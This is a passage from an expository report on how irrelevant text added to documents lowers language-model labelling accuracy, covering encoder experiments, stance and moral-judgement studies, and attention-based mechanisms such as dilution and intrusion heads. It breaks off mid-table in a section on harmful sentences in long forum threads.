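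Texts from other tasks lowered the released model's accuracy the most, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. At 800 tokens, the 95% interval for accuracy was 37–47% with these texts and 47–56% with boilerplate. Encyclopedic sentences may have done less harm than boilerplate, but this is less certain because their interval, 52–61%, overlaps with the one for boilerplate. As noted earlier, a reader could defend some of the model's errors when the added text came from other tasks, but not when it was boilerplate.

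The short-row version was 16 points better than the released model on the texts alone, but with 800 added tokens its lead shrank to 2 to 5 points for the three kinds of unrelated text. A company that tested both versions only on short, clean texts would greatly overestimate the benefit of the extra training.

Adding 800 tokens of neutral texts from the same task lowered accuracy by 12 points for the released model and by 47 for the short-row version, which moved towards the neutral label. The comparison uses only some of the 36 sentiment texts, so the figures are rough. It also involves on-topic text, which is a disputed case. Still, it shows that extra training on a task can make a classifier much more sensitive to other text from that task.

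Resemblance to useful text also matters in question answering. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) first gave generative models irrelevant passages on their own and measured how likely the models were to answer instead of declining. It then added the passages to prompts that contained a relevant one. Passages that had almost always led a model to answer lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, while those that had rarely done so lowered it much less. The same passages tended to distract different models.

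### Position of the evidence

With 800 tokens of boilerplate added and no text cut, the released model was right 62% of the time when the evidence came first, 51% when it came last and 42% when it was in the middle. Khan and T note that generative models show a similar drop in accuracy for passages in the middle of a long input.

Scores fell most when a little text preceded the evidence. In documents of 1,800 tokens, the released model scored 60% when the evidence opened the document and 38% when 100 tokens of boilerplate came first. The short-row version fell from 82% to 34%. A kettle review may therefore be much harder for such a classifier to label when it follows a short company disclaimer than when pages of notices come after it.

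Khan and T also varied the length of the document. When the evidence was 100 tokens from the start, the released model scored 29% in 400-token documents and 34% in 1,200-token documents, so extra text after the evidence did no further harm. When the evidence was at the very end, the released model's accuracy fell from 50% to 38% as the text before it grew, and the short-row version's fell from 70% to 50%.

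Text after the evidence also lowers accuracy. The released model scored 79% on the texts alone and 62% when 800 tokens of boilerplate followed them. Accuracy seems to drop with the first text added after the evidence, then level off as more is added. Text on both sides lowered accuracy more than text on one side. In the 400-token documents, accuracy was 50% with all the boilerplate before the evidence and 29% with some before and some after.

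The software sometimes inserted the evidence in the middle of a boilerplate sentence, which rarely happens in real documents. This design flaw mattered little. When Khan and T inserted the evidence between sentences instead, accuracy rose by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance.

### Two passages with different labels

Real documents can also contain two passages that point to different labels, such as a review that praises a kettle in one paragraph and complains about it in another. In their experiment with joined passages, Khan and T also varied the amount of neutral boilerplate between the two texts. The table shows how often the released model's answer matched each text, with nothing cut. The remaining answers matched neither text.

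| Boilerplate between the texts | Sentiment: first / second | Hardware failure: first / second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 68% | 21% / 44% |
| 100 tokens | 44% / 46% | 18% / 41% |
| 400 tokens | 48% / 52% | 18% / 30% |
| 900 tokens | 71% / 28% | 20% / 31% |

When the two texts were next to each other, answers matched the later one about twice as often as the earlier one. For sentiment, answers matched both texts about equally often with 100 tokens between them, and matched the earlier text more often with 900. For hardware failures, answers matched the later text more often at every distance, although at 900 tokens nearly half matched neither. In the short-row version, answers still matched the later sentiment text more often at 400 tokens, by 55% to 9%.

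Each cell covers only 80 pairs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Even so, neither the first nor the last opinion always determines the label. The same two opinions could get different labels depending on how much boilerplate is between them.

### Confidence and default answers

Users could not rely on a drop in Laya's confidence to detect distraction. With 800 added tokens, the released model was more confident with texts from other tasks (0.64) than with boilerplate (0.55), although it was right less often with them. The short-row version had an average confidence of 0.91 with texts from other tasks but was right 44% of the time.

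Many companies accept a label automatically if the model's confidence is high enough and send the rest to a person. Khan and T tried a threshold of 0.9 on the 1,800-token documents. Among documents whose evidence was fully visible, the short-row version passed the threshold on 52%, and 48% of those labels were wrong. The released model passed it on 15%, and 60% of those labels were wrong.

Khan and T also removed the evidence and left only boilerplate. The released model gave the same sentiment label to 91% of these documents and the same hardware label to 98%, so it had something like a default answer to each question. Some of the errors in the main experiment may have occurred because the model shifted towards these defaults as boilerplate filled the document, but Khan and T did not test this.

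Irrelevant text can also push answers in one direction in models that process images. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) tested such models on yes-or-no questions about pictures, with and without unrelated text. In most settings, the added text lowered both accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. The share of "yes" answers and the flip rate usually changed more when the prompt presented the same text as possibly related to the image.

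### Truncation is a separate loss

When the cut removed all the evidence, the released model gave the correct label 26% of the time. Random guessing would score 27%, and always choosing the most common label for each question would score 36%. In the same long documents, the model scored 38% when the evidence was fully visible. Its average confidence was 0.57 in both cases, so users could not tell from its confidence that the evidence was missing.

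Truncation is easy to mistake for distraction because both give longer documents worse labels. A higher token limit restores evidence lost to truncation, but it does not help a model that uses the available evidence poorly. Raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens improved the released model's accuracy by only 6 points. Splitting the text into shorter overlapping pieces helped more.

### How far the Laya results reach

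The large effects are unlikely to be due to sampling chance, but their size may differ in other settings. Khan and T tested one encoder, in English, on five questions. They trained each new version only once, and chance differences between training runs could account for a few points. No task had more than 36 texts, and Khan and T warn against drawing conclusions from differences of ten points between tasks.

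The labels came from a language model. A second model, gemma4-31b, gave the same label in 94–99% of cases, so a few percent of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. This hardly affects comparisons between kinds of distractor, because they all use the same labels.

The artificial documents are a bigger problem, because the evidence passages were very short and the boilerplate was a random shuffle of a few dozen sentences. Real long documents have headings, quotations and signatures, which might make the evidence easier or harder to find. The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant text can badly disrupt a small encoder, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in a company's actual mail.

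### Background text and stance labels

Khan and T did not test generative models. Some of the clearest measurements of labelling by such models come from stance detection, in which the model reads a text, usually a tweet, and decides whether it supports, opposes or takes no position on a target such as face masks.

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, gave eight generative models Wikipedia text about the target along with each tweet. An article on face masks does not reveal what the writer of a tweet thinks of them, although it may help with an obscure reference. Nguyen and Kim used three collections of English tweets and set the temperature to zero. In a further test, GPT-4o mini changed the Wikipedia text so that it opposed the target. These are the results for some of the models on tweets about COVID-19 measures and officials:

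| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change with Wikipedia text | Change with text against the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.4% | −12.4 points | −17.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | −3.2 points | −6.1 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | −9.1 points | −12.0 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 64.4% | −7.5 points | −14.0 points |

Adding ordinary Wikipedia text lowered accuracy for all eight models on all three collections, by 0.2 to 12.6 points. But macro F1, which gives rare labels more weight, rose for several models on tweets about American politicians.

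Nguyen and Kim asked four of the models what stance the added background text itself took, then checked whether the labels for the tweets moved towards that stance. On average they did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and collection, and these moves produced more wrong labels than right ones. The length of the added text was not related to the loss of accuracy, so for these models, what the text expressed seems to have mattered more than its length.

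Unlike in the test with meeting rooms, the added text here was about the target and might reasonably affect how a reader understands the tweet. The results are strong evidence that on-topic background can mislead a generative model, but they don't show how unrelated notices would affect its labels.

### Counting gains and losses

Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, counted how many labels became right or wrong when they added information about the writer, such as a username, a biography or up to ten similar tweets by the same person. They also tested text generated by GPT-4o mini, either a description of the target or background for the tweet. The table gives some of their results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open generative model, given no worked examples.

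| Added text | Tweets about | Number of tweets | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | German COVID-19 policy | 3,046 | 210 | 223 |
| Background for the tweet | German COVID-19 policy | 3,046 | 193 | 410 |
| Similar tweets by the writer | Company mergers | 9,263 | 717 | 1,014 |
| Description of the target | US COVID-19 debates | 1,017 | 125 | 65 |

The username row also shows little change in overall accuracy but many changes in individual labels. The number of correct labels fell by only 13, but 433 labels, or 14%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Many usernames give no information about the writer's views, so they are perhaps the closest thing to a distractor in this study.

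Beck and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, so some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, even though they averaged the counts over three runs. The rows where one kind of change clearly outnumbers the other are more informative. Generated background for the German tweets turned correct labels wrong about twice as often as it corrected wrong ones, which random variation alone would be unlikely to produce.

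In Beck and colleagues' study, adding the writer's other tweets tended to make the model label texts as opinionated when they weren't. In the US COVID-19 collection, over 90% of the new errors were "favor" or "against". The opinionated tweets seem to have pulled labels towards an opinion, much as neutral texts pulled labels towards neutral in Laya's short-row version. Beck and colleagues had suspected that long prompts caused the harm, but it did not steadily increase with the length of the added tweets.

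Generated background can shift labels toward or away from "hateful". *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared hate-speech classifiers with and without such background. The classifier with background missed 158 hateful posts, 3.6% of the test set, that the other caught. Many of these were short, openly hateful posts with lengthy background attached. The classifier with background also applied the label "hateful" to a post warning about the harm of joining a far-right group, after the background described the group's ideology.

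### Emotional stories and moral judgements

Emotional text unrelated to the question is a more direct test of irrelevance. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) chose ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative short stories from a database in which people had rated how pleasant each story was. They rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you". A positive story describes a quiet breakfast, a neutral one describes brushing out a hairdo, and a negative one describes a drunk stranger at a railway station. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

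In one experiment, four generative models labeled each of 500 everyday actions good, acceptable or wrong. A story came before the instructions, in a separate message from the action. The table shows the average probability of "wrong".

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 33% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 75% | 79% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 16% | 17% | 33% |
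| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 32% | 35% | 33% |

The neutral stories control for the effect of adding any text. Compared with them, negative stories raised the probability of "wrong" by about 15 points for Gemma, 16 for Qwen and 4 for Llama, so the unpleasant tone itself affected these small models. Tone does not explain the change in GPT-4.1, whose largest increase came after the neutral stories.

In another experiment, models chose between two actions in 687 situations where one was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average probability of the better action fell from 96% without a story to 67% after a negative one. Shaw and colleagues emphasise this fall of about 30 points, but neutral stories about things like brushing hair were enough to lower the probability to 76%. About two thirds of the fall therefore occurred with neutral stories, and the negative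 tone added the rest. For Qwen3-4B, the negative tone had the larger effect, as the probability was 99% after neutral stories and 86% after negative ones. For GPT-4.1, the probability fell from 99.8% to 98.8%.

In this experiment, the "you" in the story is also the person who then faces the choice, so a model might use the story as a clue to that person's mood. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen3-4B reason at length, its reasoning explicitly addressed whether a bad experience with a roommate would affect the person's decision. The story is therefore less clearly irrelevant here than it is in the judgements of other people's actions.

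The third test used 250 long posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The same stories that had made Qwen3-4B harsher about everyday actions made it more lenient towards the writers of these posts. The probability that it blamed only the writer was 49% without a story, 22% after a neutral one and 12% after a negative one. Negative stories made it slightly more likely to blame everyone involved, but mostly it cleared the writer. The effect of an unpleasant distractor can therefore depend on the task and the available labels.

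These figures are all average probabilities, not flip rates. In the test with clear situations, larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones in the same family. Tone may also affect the text that models generate. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) found that negative wording in a prompt led to more unrelated emotional language in the output than positive wording did.

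### Which labels are easiest to change

Some documents are more vulnerable than others, whatever text is added. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) tested six generative models on seven tasks, including assigning Yahoo Answers questions to ten topics. They added statements that suggested another label, such as a claim that Wikipedia gave a different answer. These statements give misleading information about the label, so they are not distractors in the sense used here.

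The study is still useful because it links label changes to mistakes. Jawad and Caragea gave each example an instability score based on how often the statements changed its label and how confident the model was in the new one. When this score was low, the accuracy of the original labels was often above 80% or 90%. Accuracy dropped sharply as the score rose.

For Qwen3-8B on the Yahoo topics, Jawad and Caragea then adjusted each answer's confidence for its stability. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher adjusted confidence about 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the original confidence. A label that changes under pressure therefore deserves less trust, even when the model's confidence is high. The shop might get a similar warning by adding the room-booking notice and checking whether labels change, but Jawad and Caragea did not test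 irrelevant text, which may be a weaker signal.

### Few tests on current models

Few studies directly test document labelling on current frontier models. The generative models in the stance and moral experiments are either small or no longer current, and GPT-4.1 is the strongest of them. Two newer papers are related but don't isolate the effect of irrelevant text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) has Claude Haiku rate the toxicity of online replies with and without the comment they answer, but that comment may be needed to understand the reply. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) places harmful sentences among harmless ones, but asks models to list the harmful sentences rather than assign one label to the whole document.

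The best evidence on more recent models is still the question-answering study by Zhang and colleagues, in which GPT-5.5 was fairly stable but lost accuracy on some questions. It is reasonable to expect smaller losses from strong models than from Laya or a model with 3 billion parameters, but how much smaller is unknown. There seems to be no published test that adds irrelevant sentences to documents and counts how many labels change for the frontier models of late 2026.

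## How irrelevant text alters the computation inside a model

Adding a notice about Meeting Room 4 to text about a kettle can change a model's label from "negative" to "neutral", even though the notice contains no information about the kettle. Research on language models offers four explanations, and several of them can apply at once. The notice may take attention away from the sentences about the kettle, which is called dilution. The model may copy words from the notice into its answer. The notice may weaken the model's support for the right answer without promoting any other answer. Finally, the model may have a default label that it falls back on when the evidence loses influence.

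Most of the evidence about individual components comes from models with about 7 billion parameters completing simple factual sentences. No published study seems to trace these mechanisms in a text classifier, so their role in label flips is inferred from other tasks.

### Dilution

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which bring in information from other tokens. A head gives every token a score *s*, then uses softmax to convert the scores into shares of attention:

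share of token *j* = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*s*ₖ)

The head's output is an average of the information from all the tokens, weighted by their shares of attention. The shares always add up to 1, so any attention that goes to the notice leaves less for the other tokens.

Suppose that a document has 30 evidence tokens, each with a score of 2, and that every filler token has a score of 0. Each evidence token adds e² ≈ 7.39 to the sum and each filler token adds 1, so the evidence adds about 222 in total. Beside 100 filler tokens, its share is

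222 / (222 + 100) ≈ 0.69

With 300 filler tokens, the evidence receives 42% of the attention, and with 800 it receives 22%, although no score has changed. To keep 69% with 800 filler tokens, the evidence would need a score of about 4.1 instead of 2.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this decline is unavoidable in an ordinary transformer with a finite vocabulary, for any head that covers the whole input, once the input is long enough. They showed that the gap between a head's highest and lowest scores in such a model can't exceed some fixed limit δ, so no token among *n* can receive more than e^δ / *n* of the head's attention.

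How long that takes varies greatly between heads. When Veličković and colleagues ran the small open model Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 5.7 but ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. If all the other tokens had the lowest score, a single top-scoring token among 4,000 would get about 7% of the attention with a gap of 5.7 and over 99% with a gap of 14.8.

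Diluting the relevant text with irrelevant text should make a classifier less confident but not change its label, unless something else favours another label. Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that changing one symbol in an input of length *n* changes a transformer encoder's output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, as *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) summarises the result. If a single symbol determines which of two labels is correct, the encoder can still choose correctly every time, but its probability for the correct label falls towards one half as the input gets longer.

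#### One high-scoring distractor

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* considers a different risk, that one distractor happens to get a very high attention score. Suppose each distractor has a 0.1% chance of scoring high enough to take too much attention from the evidence. If the scores are independent, the chance that none does is 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90% for 100 distractors and 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 45% for 800.

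The paper's theorem assumes that the distractors' scores follow a normal distribution. The highest of *N* such scores is then roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average, so the evidence's lead must grow at least that fast to keep accuracy high. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the highest standardised score measured was 2.29 with 20 distractor sentences and 2.96 with 100, close to the formula's 2.45 and 3.04. The scores were not exactly normal, and at 100 sentences they were not independent either.

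Higher peaks did not necessarily cause mistakes. In a related test, Gemma-3-4B-IT found a secret code every time among up to 400 sentences of generic filler. The form of the added text mattered more in a test where Claude Sonnet 4 had to find one fact, such as the name of a character's castle, among 300 short records. It answered all the questions correctly when the other records were unrelated, but only 89% when they gave other characters' castles in the same format. The inputs were about equally long, so dilution by length can't explain the difference.

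*Context Poisoning* also reports a larger effect. Adding one look-alike sentence to the secret-code test cut accuracy from 100% to 67%, and adding two cut it to 33%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the look-alikes repeated the true sentence with a different number, so nothing in the text showed which code was correct. Guessing among the codes would score 50% with one look-alike and 33% with two.

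#### Comparison with the encoder results

Dilution explains only part of Laya's drop in accuracy. In the example with 30 evidence tokens, the evidence's share of attention halves between 300 and 800 filler tokens, but the released model's accuracy stopped falling after 300 tokens of boilerplate. Accuracy was still well above the model's score without evidence, so it could have fallen further.

Passages from other tasks did more harm than the same amount of boilerplate. Dilution can explain this if the passages get higher attention scores than boilerplate does. If each of 800 added tokens had a score of 1 instead of 0, the evidence's share of attention would be 9% instead of 22%. The explanation then depends on the added text's content as well as its length. Dilution also doesn't explain why the short-row version stayed so confident while getting many labels wrong.

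### Copying words from the input

Language models tend to give a word a higher probability once it has appeared in their input, whether or not it is relevant. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this *contextual entrainment* in *Llama See, Llama Do* and found it in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. They had the models complete sentences such as "Greece is located on the continent of" with different text placed before them. Adding "Japan is in Asia" made the wrong answer "Asia" more likely, and so did adding the single word "Asia". Even adding a random word such as "Promotion" made that word more likely to come next.

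These words usually started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, which rose by a factor of 10 to 100. Even so, a word that goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 is still far less likely than an answer at 0.9. On questions about capital cities, the distracting word's average rank among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next words rose from about 1,757th to 38th, but the right answer stayed in first place.

For a classifier, copying should matter most when the distractor contains the name of a label. "Report any positive test result to reception" expresses no opinion about a kettle, but it could make the label "positive" more likely. The effect may be small, since the prompt usually lists every label already. Copying also can't explain why office notices without label words lowered Laya's accuracy, and an encoder doesn't generate words.

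#### Finding the heads involved

To find the heads behind this effect, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads an on-off switch. They then used a training procedure to search for a small set of heads whose removal would widen the gap between the right answer and the distracting word. For capital cities, they found 36 heads. Switching these off moved the distracting word back to about 1,290th place and had little effect on the model's other abilities. Other kinds of facts involved different sets of 30 to 110 heads.

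Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency for whole sentences in 26 models. After reading "Paris is part of France," models became more likely to answer "Which country is Tokyo in?" by repeating the sentence about Paris. Across six of the models, the average log-probability per token of the repeated sentence rose by 2.02, making each token about 7.5 times as likely on average.

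Liu and Chu also found a set of heads, 2–4% of the total, that affect copying for many kinds of facts. Switching off these heads roughly halved the increase in copying. The models answered 77.5% of the questions correctly without an added sentence, 60.7% with one, and 64.5% with one and the heads off. Halving the increase in copying therefore recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy. Copying probably causes only part of the damage, although switching off heads also does some harm of its own.

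Larger models generally repeated sentences less. In a test of the Qwen3 family with opinion statements, adding a statement raised its log-probability by 3.91 in the smallest model and 3.35 in the largest. But the added text raised the probability of other sentences on similar topics more in larger models. A large model may therefore be less likely to copy a distractor word for word but still move towards its subject or tone.

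Training to follow instructions also reduced the effect of irrelevant text. Adding a fact about something else lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks this training, from 79% to 45%. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 79% to 73%. Studies of base models may therefore overestimate how easily irrelevant text distracts the chat models that companies use.

The test with opinion statements is the closest of these tests to stance labelling. Liu and Chu put a statement about one issue, such as having immigrants as neighbours, before a question about another, such as the importance of family. When a model's usual answer was supportive, it stayed supportive 82% of the time after a supportive statement about the other issue and 73% of the time after an opposing one.

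### Weaker support for the right answer

Copying can lower the probability of the right answer by making other words more likely. *The Intrusion Pathway* examines a more puzzling effect, in which the right answer's own score falls although the added text suggests no other answer. This score is the number the model gives each possible next word before softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The table shows how text placed before the running example, "The capital of Germany is", changed the score of "Berlin".

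| Text added before the sentence | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did.

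A lower score for the right answer does not always bring the model closer to a wrong answer, because the scores of other words may fall too. In Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant sentences lowered the right answer's score by 1.45 on average but its lead over the best wrong answer by only 0.28. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens did more harm, lowering the score by 1.88 and the lead by 1.20. In Qwen2.5-7B, short irrelevant sentences raised both the score and the lead.

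#### What happens to "Germany" and "Computers"

The study followed the two words through five base models:

1. Some parts of each layer process one token at a time and add related information to it, such as facts about Germany to "Germany". The irrelevant sentence left this information almost unchanged.
2. The same parts add related information to "Computers".
3. Copying heads carry content from "Computers" to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
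4. Heads that pick out possible answers largely pass over the irrelevant text. They gave unrelated filler about 1% of their attention, compared with 19–27% for an answer stated in the input.

The model therefore still had its information about Germany, and the attention heads that pick out answers did not shift their attention to the sentence about computers. The harm had to come from elsewhere in the computation.

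#### Finding intrusion heads

The researchers gave each head an *intrusion score*. Let *a* be the share of attention that the head, at the last position, gives to the irrelevant text. Let *D* be the head's direct contribution to the right answer's score without that text, and *D*′ its contribution with it. Then

intrusion score = average of *a* × max(0, *D* − *D*′)

The study scores each attention head on an example by multiplying the share of attention it gives the irrelevant text by the drop in its contribution. A head that gives the text 20% of its attention, and whose contribution falls from 0.9 to 0.4, scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A head whose contribution doesn't change scores 0, even if it gives the text half of its attention. The study calls the highest-scoring heads *intrusion heads*.

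These heads support the right answer less by definition, but the researchers also found where the loss comes from. A head's output is a sum of contributions from different tokens, so they could measure the irrelevant text's contribution separately. "Computers are useful" promoted words related to computers but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". The loss came mainly from the question's tokens contributing less. In GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the five models, the heads' support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and the irrelevant text directly accounted for only 0.04 of this.

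The weakening may be partly due to these heads shifting attention to the irrelevant text. In GPT-2 XL, they shifted 25 percentage points of their attention to it, including 9 points from the words that state the relation, such as "capital". In Llama-3.1-8B, however, they shifted only 9 points, 8 of them from the marker that opens every text. The largest loss in that model was in what the heads took from the last position, perhaps because earlier layers had already changed the information stored there.

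Intrusion heads also account for much less of the problem in newer models. The researchers took the outputs of the top twenty heads from a run without the irrelevant text and inserted them into the run that included it. For short irrelevant sentences, this recovered 93% of the right answer's lost score in GPT-2 XL and 58% in Pythia-6.9B, but only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B and 18% in Mistral-7B.

The right answer's score fell as irrelevant text was added, then levelled off at about 50 tokens. This is closer to how Laya's accuracy levelled off early than to the steady decline that dilution predicts. It is only a resemblance, because Laya is an encoder and the study tested only models that generate text.

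In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 36 heads that Niu and colleagues linked to copying country capitals was among the top twenty intrusion heads. This is weak evidence that the two sets are specialised for different functions, because random sets of these sizes would share less than one head on average.

### Masking heads and replacing internal states

*The Intrusion Pathway* also tests whether changing these heads restores correct answers. The more practical method masks the added text from about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, when they process the last position. Softmax then spreads the blocked attention over the remaining tokens. If a head had given the added text 20% of its attention, every other token's share would grow by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. The mask therefore removes the head's direct input from the added text and also strengthens its input from the question.

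The researchers chose the heads once, using simple factual sentences, and then tested the mask on four question-answering benchmarks with irrelevant material. On average, the mask recovered about 57% of the accuracy the models had lost.

Individual results differed widely from that average. In PubMedQA, the benchmark most similar to classification, a model answers medical research questions with yes, no or maybe. Mistral-7B scored 86% with only the relevant abstract, and 58% with either two or four irrelevant abstracts added. The mask raised the score to 79% with four irrelevant abstracts but had no effect with two. The mask reduced accuracy in one case, where Pythia-6.9B scored 66% with one irrelevant abstract added and 57% once the mask was applied. It had scored 62% with only the relevant abstract.

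Masking would be hard to use on the kettle review because someone has to specify which text to block, and the complaint and the notice are in the same document. When the mask blocked useful and irrelevant text that appeared together, the right answer became less likely in three of the five models. Masking only the notice would require knowing that it is irrelevant, and the shop could then delete it instead. Masking also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not offer.

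The second method replaces the model's entire internal state at the last position with the state from a run without the irrelevant text. It recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. The researchers call this an oracle because it requires the clean input in advance. The high figure is not very surprising because the replacement happens near the end of the model, at layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, when the state already contains most of the information used to predict the next token. But the result shows that distractor information still stored at other positions does little further harm in the last few layers.

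### A pull towards a default label

Weaker evidence alone does not determine which wrong label a classifier chooses. Many classifiers favour some labels before receiving any evidence, a tendency known as *label bias*. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) measured this bias in GPT-2 and GPT-3 by replacing the text with a content-free input such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give every label the same probability.

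Suppose the shop's classifier gives "N/A" probabilities of 0.20 for negative, 0.60 for neutral and 0.20 for positive, and gives the kettle review alone 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The table shows what happens in a simple model where a distractor reduces the influence of the evidence.

| Influence of the evidence | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
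| One quarter | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

For "negative", the evidence multiplies the default probability by 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. At half influence, the multiplier is the square root of 4, which gives 0.20 × 2 = 0.40. The same calculation gives 0.28 for "neutral" and 0.12 for "positive", and dividing each of the three numbers by their sum gives the second row. At one quarter influence, the label changes to "neutral" even though nothing in the distractor supports that label.

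If this explanation is right, errors should shift towards the default label instead of spreading evenly across the labels. Laya's default answers to documents of pure boilerplate fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

Zhao and colleagues corrected the bias by adjusting the model's output so that the input "N/A" gets equal probabilities for all labels. In the example, this means dividing each probability by its default and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At one quarter influence, this gives 0.49 for negative, 0.24 for neutral and 0.27 for positive, so the label is negative again. Across their tasks, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. They tested it on prompts with worked examples and did not test distractors.

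The default depends on the text used to measure it. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model may treat them as a match because they are identical, so the test itself introduces a bias.

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the documents that the model has to classify. Each random text has the average length of a document, and the default probability of a label is the average over *M* such texts:

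default probability of label *y* = (1/*M*) Σ *P*(*y* | random text *j*)

For the shop, this would mean mixing words from many reviews. The resulting text has the vocabulary of reviews but expresses no clear opinion, so it probably shows the default label for reviews better than "N/A" does. The shop could also classify the office notice alone to find out which way the notice pushes the label.

### Wrong answers and attention to distractors

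*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model gave much more attention to misleading text added to simple arithmetic problems when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. One problem mentions a cat and a dog and adds an irrelevant statement about the probability that they have certain weights.

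We would expect this result if attention to distractors caused mistakes, but the comparison can't establish that it does. The mistake might instead cause the attention, because once the model has started to calculate with the animals' weights, it has to refer back to the sentence that contains them. More confusing problems may also lead to both more mistakes and more attention to every part of the text. And as Lee and colleagues note, a model may attend to a distractor to identify and dismiss it.

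To test whether attention to irrelevant text changes the answer, *The Intrusion Pathway* altered the attention heads in the middle third of each model. Blocking these heads' attention from the last position to the irrelevant text raised the right answer's score by at most 0.17. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without the irrelevant text recovered 41–90% of the lost score in four of the five models. Most of the harm that passed through these heads therefore did not come from their own attention to the irrelevant text from that position.

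## Irrelevant text in emails, medical notes, online threads and other real documents

Researchers wrote or chose most of the distractors described so far, but real documents contain similar text that nobody meant as a test. Suppose that a complaint about the kettle reaches the shop by email:

> The kettle leaks, and I would like my money back.
>
> Alex Martin, Regional Sales Manager
> Winner of the 2025 Excellent Service Award
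> This message is confidential. If it reached you by mistake, delete it immediately.

Only the first line is about what the customer wants. The customer's email program adds the signature and legal notice to every message. The word "Excellent" in the signature could push a sentiment label towards positive, and "immediately" in the legal notice could push an urgency label towards high. A reply usually quotes earlier messages too, which may include the shop's cheerful greeting.

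Doctors often copy passages from a patient's earlier notes, so a note about a broken wrist may still describe last year's pneumonia. Software that saves web pages also saves menus, cookie notices and advertisements, and transcripts of phone calls include small talk. In *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) point to a newer source of irrelevant text, ambient dictation, in which software listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note.

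Companies can also create distractors by putting several documents in one request to save money. *Judged in Company* (2026) reports that a model's judgment of one item depends on the other items in the prompt.

Quoted emails and old medical history are sometimes relevant to the label. The reply "Still not fixed" means little without the quoted message it answers, and last year's pneumonia may matter if the label is the patient's risk of complications. A company that removes this text before classification can therefore lose evidence for the correct label.

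### Harmful sentences in long threads

On a forum, most of the irrelevant text is other people's harmless posts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (October 2025), Ghorbanpour and Fraser measured how well three small open models (Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3) find harmful sentences among harmless ones. The sentences came from three labelled collections, mainly of tweets and Wikipedia comments.

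The results use two measures. *Recall* is the share of harmful sentences that the model finds, and *precision* is the share of flagged sentences that are harmful. If a thread has 20 harmful sentences and the model flags 24 sentences, 18 of them harmful, recall is 18 / 20 = 90% and precision is 18 / 24 = 75%.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser first showed the models one sentence at a time and asked for a yes or no, as in ordinary classification. The table gives recall, then precision.

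| Collection | Share harmful | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHC (hate speech) | 38% | 89% / 48% | 71% / 59% | 90% / 49% |
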